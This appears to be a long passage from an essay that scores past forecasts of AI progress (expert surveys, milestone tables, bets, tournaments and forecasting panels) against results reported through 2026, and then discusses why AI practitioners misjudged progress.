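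Experts appear to have still underestimated AI progress in 2026, at least on one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked, starting on April 20, how long a task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, 18 minutes short of the median forecast with almost eight months left in the year.

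### Two questions, 77 years apart

The surveys' most quoted results are about when human-level AI will arrive, and these depend heavily on how the question is asked. Most of the 2016 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labor. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concern what is feasible rather than what companies adopt.

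| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2016 it was 77 years later. The median estimate of the chance of automation within 20 years was 10% for every task and 0.01% for every occupation. Respondents asked about the single occupation of AI researcher gave it an even chance of being automated within 50 years, which was ten years later than the other group's date for machines that can do every task.

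Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through real jobs may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or answered about when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

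On every question, people also gave later dates when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year. In 2016, the median researcher asked for a year expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the median researcher asked for a probability gave it a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years when researchers chose the year and in 34 years when they chose the probability.

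This second effect also changes how many of the 32 milestones the researchers of 2016 seem to have expected by 2026. The median probabilities from those given a ten-year deadline add up to about 13. Estimating the same total from those who named years gives 18 or 19. Levermore could use only the second group, because the first had given no probabilities for dates before 2026. Estimates that differ this much are rough impressions rather than forecasts, so a scorer should not give much weight to a date that turns out exactly right.

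### The milestones in December 2026

By the summer of 2026, the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed. In the table, the verdicts for 2023 are Levermore's and Alexander's, and "disputed" means that they disagreed with each other or with Zhang and colleagues. A milestone is marked "met" in the last column only if one of these scorers had already accepted it or a later result shows that AI reached it. AI has probably reached some of the milestones marked "unclear".

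| Milestone | Median in 2016 (years away) | 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Met | Met |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | Not met | Unclear |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | Met | Met |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 5 | Not met | Unclear |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 5 | Not met | Unclear |
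| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | Met | Met |
| Answer easily searched factual questions | 5 | Met | Met |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | Not met | Unclear |
| Handle telephone banking | 6 | Not met | Unclear |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 | Not met | Unclear |
| Write a good high school history essay | 7 | Disputed | Met |
| Recognize an object after seeing one picture | 8 | Not met | Unclear |
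| Win at Go with a human amount of practice | 8.5 | Not met | Unclear |
| Translate a new language from subtitled films | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 10 | Met | Met |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 10 | Met | Met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
| Play any new computer game like a novice | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
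| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | Disputed | Met |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
| Assemble any Lego set | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | Met | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | Met | Met |
| Answer questions that experts have not settled | 10 | Met | Met |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
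| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
| Explain the moves in a computer game | 10 | Met | Met |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | Not met | Unclear |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 20 | Not met | Unclear |
| Write a best-selling story | 30 | Not met | Unclear |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | Not met | Met |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | Not met | Met |

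The two most distant predicted dates were the most wrong. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model of the same name had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The questions had been public for a year, so the model might have seen solutions. But later systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so memory alone can't explain AI's skill at mathematics.

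The theorem milestone requires a machine to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and to come up with those theorems itself. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven with almost no help.

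Some of the results far exceed the milestone's standard. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

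In some cases the machine had to find the theorem as well as the proof, though a strict judge could object that people chose the problems. For example, mathematicians had long wanted to know how fast the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers must grow with n, and many expected the answer to be close to n². OpenAI's AI established that it is n^2.25, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The milestone also concerns only what a leading lab could build within a year, so it is fair to count it as met.

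The 2023 survey added the harder milestone of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The researchers gave AI an even chance of reaching it within 27 years, ten years later than they expected AI to be able to wire a new house. AI reached it in less than three years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if he is right and the agents had more human help than the milestone allows, the October results include solutions to other old problems that would satisfy it.

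The physical milestones are harder to judge. Robot hands in general use still rely on slow pinching grips, which suggests that robots can't yet assemble Lego or fold laundry at a shop worker's speed. But the survey question was whether a leading lab could do each task within a year if it made a serious effort, and one might be able to. AI still lost to the best Angry Birds players in mid-2023, but few labs have much reason to work on the game, so that result doesn't show whether a serious effort would succeed.

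The favorable verdict of 2023 therefore needs one correction. AI has reached at least 14 of the 32 milestones, already more than the 13 expected by the researchers who were given a deadline. If it has also reached four or five of the unclear milestones, the total would match the higher forecast of 18 or 19. The researchers may still prove to have been about right on the overall pace.

The researchers were too confident that the hardest milestones would not be reached. In 2023, none of the four milestones they had rated below 10% had happened, but now at least two have, both in mathematics. Researchers given a ten-year deadline had put each of the two at 5%, so each adds a squared error of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. Averaged over 32 milestones, the two together raise the Brier score by about 0.06, from 0.21 to 0.27, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A machine that can prove new theorems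 can presumably also win a student contest, so this is closer to one large surprise than to two independent ones. Still, many of these researchers use mathematics for a living, and it was the subject they knew best.

### Compared with the public skeptics

The surveyed researchers did better than the best-known skeptics on programming. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of writing simple Python programs within ten years, and it took about five. In 2017 François Chollet wrote that programming was out of reach of deep learning, however much data it had. His test was harder, since he meant whole products and the researchers were asked about a sorting routine of a few lines. But anyone who believed him would have stopped watching for progress, whereas the survey gave readers reason to expect the first results by the mid-2020s.

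On language, too, the researchers gave specific forecasts. They expected AI to answer three kinds of factual question within five to ten years and to write a decent school essay within seven. By Alexander's count, the survey's dates for these four tasks were off by at most four years. Gary Marcus thought in 2018 that open-ended inference was beyond deep learning, and Douglas Hofstadter thought that real understanding was very far away, but neither gave a date. Combining many people's answers helps the survey here because it hides the views of those who would have said "never" or "next year".

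Rodney Brooks's forecasts about robots have held up better than those of the surveyed researchers. The researchers expected a machine to fold laundry at a shop worker's speed by about the end of 2021 and to assemble any Lego set by 2026, while Brooks forecast in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. The forecasts are not strictly comparable, because a single lab's demonstration would meet the survey's criterion but not Brooks's. But in 2023, more than a year after the median date for laundry folding, neither Levermore nor Alexander found a robot that could do it as the survey required. Levermore's overall impression was that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

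The survey respondents and the skeptics differed more in how much doubt they expressed than in their dates for human-level AI. The survey's date of 2061 is close to Geoffrey Hinton's "no sooner than 2070". But its respondents collectively gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, while none of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's poll chose the next ten years. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, so the 10% forecast receives a Brier penalty of only 0.01. Readers in 2016 could also learn from that forecast that early arrival was possible, which they could not have learned from Hinton's date or Etzioni's headline.

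## Did optimists, people worried about AI, or trained forecasters do better?

A wrong forecast shows poor judgment only if other people did better with the same information. The skeptics' rivals were optimists who expected human-level AI soon, people who feared it, and forecasters who worked from trends and probabilities. These groups overlap. Many people feared AI because they expected it to improve quickly, and some of them became skilled forecasters.

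### Optimists who named a date

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the rules, each judge talks to the computer and to three people for two hours each. The bet is still open, but a win would not settle whether Kurzweil was right about human-level AI, just as success on the Winograd schemas did not settle it.

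In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. It did not arrive by 2018, so his first forecast has a squared error of only 0.01. His second will have a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it arrives by 2028. Legg would therefore get little credit under a Brier score, which averages these errors, even if human-level AI arrived in 2028. But a reader who believed him in 2011 would then have been much better prepared than one who believed the skeptics.

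Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by the end of 2029, while Oren Etzioni said in about 2015 that it would not arrive within 20 years. If it arrives after 2029 but before about 2035, both will have been wrong by a few years.

Optimists have a poor record on products. Car makers promised driverless cars years before anyone could deliver them, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within ten years.

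### People worried about AI

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He knew them mainly as donors to global health charities and was surprised that most of them wanted to talk about AI risk. He wrote in Vox that he feared that speculation about a nonexistent technology was distracting a valuable movement.

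Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews called it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He concedes less than his title suggests. The people he met disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and still do, but they shared a belief that AI would probably improve quickly and might transform society. Matthews thinks they were right to take that possibility seriously. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting. He now thinks those institutions were worse at predicting the future than he had supposed, or less interested in trying.

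Matthews also notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, it was on course for $650–700 billion. But Matthews's sample of people is not neutral. He works for a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and the people he remembers from 2015 include a co-founder of Anthropic and the founder of a well-known safety research group. He says he has forgotten some of the others. His friends' careers show that AI became important, but not that it is as dangerous as they feared.

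The contrary evidence is the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to spread worry about AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) lists forecasts of his that turned out badly. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither happened, and the AI forecast failed much more clearly than any of the skeptics' predictions about human-level AI.

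Yudkowsky also misjudged how AI would improve. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using a deep insight and little computing power to write an AI clever enough to rewrite itself. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more, and Garfinkel finds that view closer to what has happened since. Companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on computing infrastructure, which makes the evidence for Hanson's view even stronger. But Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, and he praised Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.

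Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky, who was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. One commenter objected that most people have no such list of mistakes because they never made big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". That is a good reason to study Yudkowsky's arguments but a weaker reason to trust his probabilities, since original thinkers can be badly calibrated.

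The two retrospectives are compatible because Matthews and Garfinkel were judging different things. Matthews chose cases that favor people worried about AI, and Garfinkel chose cases that count against one of them. People worried about AI were right that it deserved attention in 2015, but the most prominent of them had predicted dates that were far too early and had been wrong about the method. Nobody can yet score the forecast that matters most to them, which is whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

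### An olympiad gold medal at 8% and 16%

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued for years about how suddenly AI will advance. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked within a few years. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which gifted high school students attempt six hard problems.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He had thought about it for a few hours and described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

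They measured the stakes in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival did earns one bit of credit:

credit = log₂(own probability of the outcome / rival's probability)

Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, because both had expected that outcome.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than Christiano's, but both were poor, with squared errors of 0.71 and 0.85. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which neither system solved.

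Luck played a part. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had solved. Another hard problem in the set might have kept both systems below gold. Christiano had warned that with four contests to try, an AI might get an easy year.

He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Few of the skeptics quoted in the press ever named an event that would change their minds, or said by how much.

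### Extending a line on a graph

Some forecasters relied less on intuition. In April 2016 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage plotted the best scores that any single program had achieved across several dozen Atari games, with 100% representing the score of a professional human tester. He extended the trend in the record median score as both a straight line and an exponential curve. In May he predicted that this record would reach about 190–250% by the end of the year.

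Two DeepMind papers that autumn reported scores, one near the bottom of that range and one near the top. Brundage noted that only the higher score counted, since he had forecast the record, and judged the forecast "about right". It was a modest success, because the range was wide and the deadline was seven months away. He also gave an even chance that an AI would beat a professional at the video game StarCraft by the end of 2018, and DeepMind's AlphaStar did so 12 days before the deadline. But his wider set of forecasts for 2017 did little better than chance. Many of them concerned events for which he had no past trend to extend, such as an "impressive" result in transferring skills between tasks.

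In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave forecasters a harder task. He paid for a contest to predict how well AI would do on four tests, with $5,000 in prizes for each. One test, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from high school to professional level. The third measured how well AI could recognize actions in videos, and the fourth how well it could classify pictures altered to fool it.

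The best system then scored about 7% on MATH. The contestants expected 52% by 2025, which astonished Steinhardt. He doubted that his own range would have reached 50%, and one person had told his group that the test was pointless because AI was nowhere near able to do it. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years ahead of the contestants' forecast. Steinhardt (2023) writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first year's results were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Progress was slower than they expected only on the altered pictures.

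The paid forecasters had therefore underestimated progress badly, and Steinhardt, a specialist, had underestimated it even more. He then registered his own forecasts for mid-2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, so he had adjusted well after one year of feedback. Two results are too few to show that he was well calibrated, but he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did better than the other groups he compared.

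The two cases suggest that extending a trend works better when scores have risen steadily for several years. Atari scores had done so before Brundage extrapolated them. MATH was new, and its short, nearly flat record gave forecasters little reason to expect the jump that came when Google trained a large language model on mathematical text.

### Superforecasters against specialists

Superforecasters are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics, and most are not specialists in the subjects they forecast. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with specialists. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022 and that 38 of the questions they forecast had been settled by mid-2025. Those 38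 questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show the probabilities they assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages.

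| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. On the olympiad, the specialists were close to Christiano's 8%, while Yudkowsky's 16% was higher than either group's average. Yudkowsky had also answered earlier, before Minerva showed how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

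Across all 38 questions, however, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the specialists in each field expected faster progress in its technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The climate specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

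Expecting little change is usually a good habit. The Forecasting Research Institute also tested two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, and individual forecasters beat neither. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A superforecaster who had learned from geopolitics to expect little change would do well on most questions and badly on those about AI in 2022–2025.

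Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a global catastrophe was. On this evidence, someone who was right about MATH is not a better guide to whether AI will destroy humanity. The institute will make a harder comparison in 2030, when it checks whether Nick Bostrom says that human-level AI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

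### A Millennium Prize Problem

The institute has since set up a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from AI companies and policy institutes. In most of their forecasts, the experts expect much less progress than the heads of AI companies, who have said that superintelligence is imminent.

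LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025, on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups largely agreed.

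OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the survey. That November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Every group's forecasts about mathematics were much too cautious.

The experts' reasons show how this happened. Some pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If problems fell at that steady rate, the chance of at least one solution in any five years would be

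1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 18%

which is close to the panel's 20% for 2030. That rate describes human mathematicians, however, and says little about a method that had never seriously tried. Others argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts such problems need, or that language models would have to give way to a different design.

Experts disagreed widely, and the top quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Many of those who gave higher odds cited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his team and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Another company's AI solved Navier–Stokes 20 months later, close to his estimate. One cautious expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

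Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, gave 40% for 2030, about double the medians for both groups. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says the biggest factor was how seriously to take Hassabis. But he gave 2% for 2027, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but the institute cannot recognize the solution before September 2028, so the 2027 question will count as a miss for AI. Mayland will get an excellent score on that question even though he did not foresee the mathematics.

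A version of the question on Metaculus had no deadline for recognition in the next few years. In it, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, whenever that happened, and 230 forecasters gave this a 38% chance before the 2026 results. Since so many kinds of forecaster thought the event unlikely, the miss is stronger evidence that it was hard to foresee than that any one group had poor judgment.

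In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average was 0.20 levels higher than the previous summer, and the superforecasters' was 0.39 levels higher. The superforecasters had been the more cautious group in 2022, but they now expected some things sooner than the experts did. They thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts thought it would do so by 2030. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AI can outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, assuming they ever do. The median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

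### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents are a useful sample of people who worry about AI, because three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most of those who worked in AI had five years of experience or less. Epoch AI's review compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

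| Question | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
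| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. The forecasters did well on the tests, correctly expecting large gains. They were too cautious on four of the five, though only slightly on two. The biggest surprise was revenue, which they expected to be roughly half what the companies achieved, even though people often accuse this group of believing the companies' hype. An outdated starting figure explains some of the gap, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from that level, revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

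They did less well at predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological and similar weapons. All three rose, so their average squared error was about 0.26, no better than if they had said 50% each time. They also overestimated how much the public would worry. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the others, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

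Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who had underestimated the length of tasks AI agents would be able to do in 2026, came third of the 421. In January 2026 she made ten more forecasts. For each of five areas, she gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to do one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance that it would be able to do a harder one. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten forecasts should come true.

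She scored them on August 13 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task at 80% | Task at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: no |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival: not yet |
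| Making games | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent game: no |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

Several systems got perfect scores at the July olympiad, a year after all of them had failed to solve the hardest problem. Cotra was unsure about the journal paper only because AI still explained its results badly. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of manuscripts in October, which removes most of that doubt.

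Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, although people she respected had told her in January that the forecasts were too bold. Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while video and logistics were roughly on track. She thinks planning a wedding would expose AI agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment. She also warns that tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast tend to be the easiest for AI, so a list like hers may exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else.

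### Who erred in which direction

Since 2021, nearly everyone has underestimated AI's progress on tests with clear right answers, and the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated it most. AI specialists did somewhat better, and people who thought AI might soon transform the world did better still, though even their forecasts for mathematics and revenue were too low. People mostly expected too much when outcomes depended on permission, reliable hardware or the public's attention. Optimists expected driverless cars and automated radiology too soon, and the worried respondents of the AI Digest survey expected public alarm that did not come.

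These samples are tiny. The tournament's evidence against superforecasters comes from four AI questions, which are not independent because improvements in the same language models raised all four results. Yudkowsky's win over Christiano is a single event, so it is weak evidence. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents but only ten questions that could be resolved, and more respondents would not have made it a better test of whether such people foresee progress in general.

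Most of these forecasters also had evidence that the skeptics of 2015 lacked. By 2021 they could try GPT-3, and by 2025 they had seen several years of rapid progress. Their better results therefore don't show that the earlier skeptics judged badly. For human-level AI, the fairest comparison is with people who named dates in the same period or earlier. Yudkowsky's early date has proved wrong, while Legg's even chance by 2028, Kurzweil's 2029 and Etzioni's 2035 are still open.

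## Why did people who built AI systems misjudge them?

Practitioners made their biggest mistakes about language, programming and mathematics, and few about robots and jobs. Excessive caution alone does not explain this pattern, because the same caution about robot hands turned out to be right. Researchers and bloggers have proposed several explanations, and a good one has to account for the accurate predictions as well as the mistaken ones.

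### Judging the future by this year's tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky offered one explanation in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Heads of AI laboratories were writing articles saying that human-level AI was decades away, and Yudkowsky found that they typically gave three reasons: they did not know how to build it with current methods, they knew how hard it was to make even current systems work, and they saw every day how stupid those systems were. He suspected that they were really estimating how long building it would take with their current tools and knowledge.

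The tools for building AI systems were improving fast. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years, though he did not know how much expertise the respondents had. Engineers rarely feel this improvement because companies pay them to work on whatever is still barely possible, so their own work stays hard even as the systems get much better.

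Yudkowsky also thought that many experts had no model of future progress. His evidence was that the conference panel fell silent when he asked what would be impossible within two years. He argued that anyone who can rule things out for decades should already have two-year predictions, which are easier to make. But people can be unsure which tasks AI will master in two years and still have reasons to doubt that it will master all of them in thirty. One panelist did answer, naming a figure for Winograd schemas, and turned out to be right.

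Yudkowsky's explanation, that researchers judged by their current tools, doesn't account for why they were wrong about language rather than robots. Robots are also frustrating to build, and Rodney Brooks drew on that experience when he pointed out that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. His forecast has held up because the tools for building hands kept improving slowly. The explanation is incomplete without a reason why the tools for language improved so much faster.

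### Knowing less than the leading project

Yudkowsky's second argument was that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the most advanced group knows, while most experts know only what is common knowledge in their field. Even the most advanced group may not realize a breakthrough is close until shortly before it happens. He wrote that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one.

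Aird (2020) checked these stories, which the philosopher Toby Ord had also used, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. The only source for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. He may have misremembered the remark, embellished it, or made it in a moment of frustration. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and then explained that he meant "ten percent". Events with a ten percent chance should happen about one time in ten, so Fermi may not have made a mistake.

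The choice of examples is also a problem. Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell all drew on the same few cases, probably because they had read one another. Aird points out that someone looking for failed forecasts could find four whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. One reader replied, correctly, that Aird had not shown the stories about Wright and Fermi to be false. But the stories show only that leading experts can be surprised, not how often it happens.

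The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weaker than it looks, because governments kept that work secret, while AI laboratories published most of theirs in the 2010s. The best-known skeptics were insiders too. Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI research, and François Chollet worked at Google. In 2017, the year Chollet wrote that programming was beyond the reach of deep learning, other researchers at Google published the network design behind today's language models. Their paper was mainly about translation, so it probably gave him little reason to change his mind.

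The 2022 survey of researchers is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. Some respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. Some of them may have misread the question, but others had probably missed the results, even though they were public. Machine learning had become too large for anyone to follow all of it. Secrecy now adds to the problem, because outsiders could not use the OpenAI model that produced hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026.

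This explanation fits the errors moderately well. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest language models, so most researchers had no direct experience of them. But it does not explain why Chollet and LeCun, who worked for two of those companies, were also skeptical.

### Expecting new ideas rather than more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argued that most AI researchers had worked as if the amount of available computation would never change. That is nearly true during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. But over a slightly longer period, Sutton wrote, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available", and over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit it had beaten the alternatives by a wide margin. A researcher can therefore learn from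 every project that progress comes from ideas, and still be wrong about what drives progress over a decade.

The skeptics' statements fit this account. Andrew Ng expected human-level AI to need "significantly different algorithms", Gary Marcus wanted "entirely different sorts of tools", and Chollet thought that more data would not help. By contrast, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who counted on computing power, correctly forecast in 2007 that a machine would master Go within ten years. But the skeptics also lacked evidence that came later. Betting on scaling was much more of a guess before 2020, when researchers at OpenAI published "scaling laws", formulas for how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers add computation, data and parameters.

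This explanation best fits the pattern of errors. The internet supplied huge amounts of text and code to train on, and a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so a model can practice without a person marking its work. There is no comparable record of what hands feel when they fold a shirt, and a real robot can't practice faster than real time. Employment depends on employers, customers and laws as well as on what a model can do. However, it is easy to choose an explanation like this after seeing the results. It also doesn't easily account for Geoffrey Hinton's prediction. Few people had seen more clearly what data and computation could do, yet in 2015 he still expected nothing before 2070.

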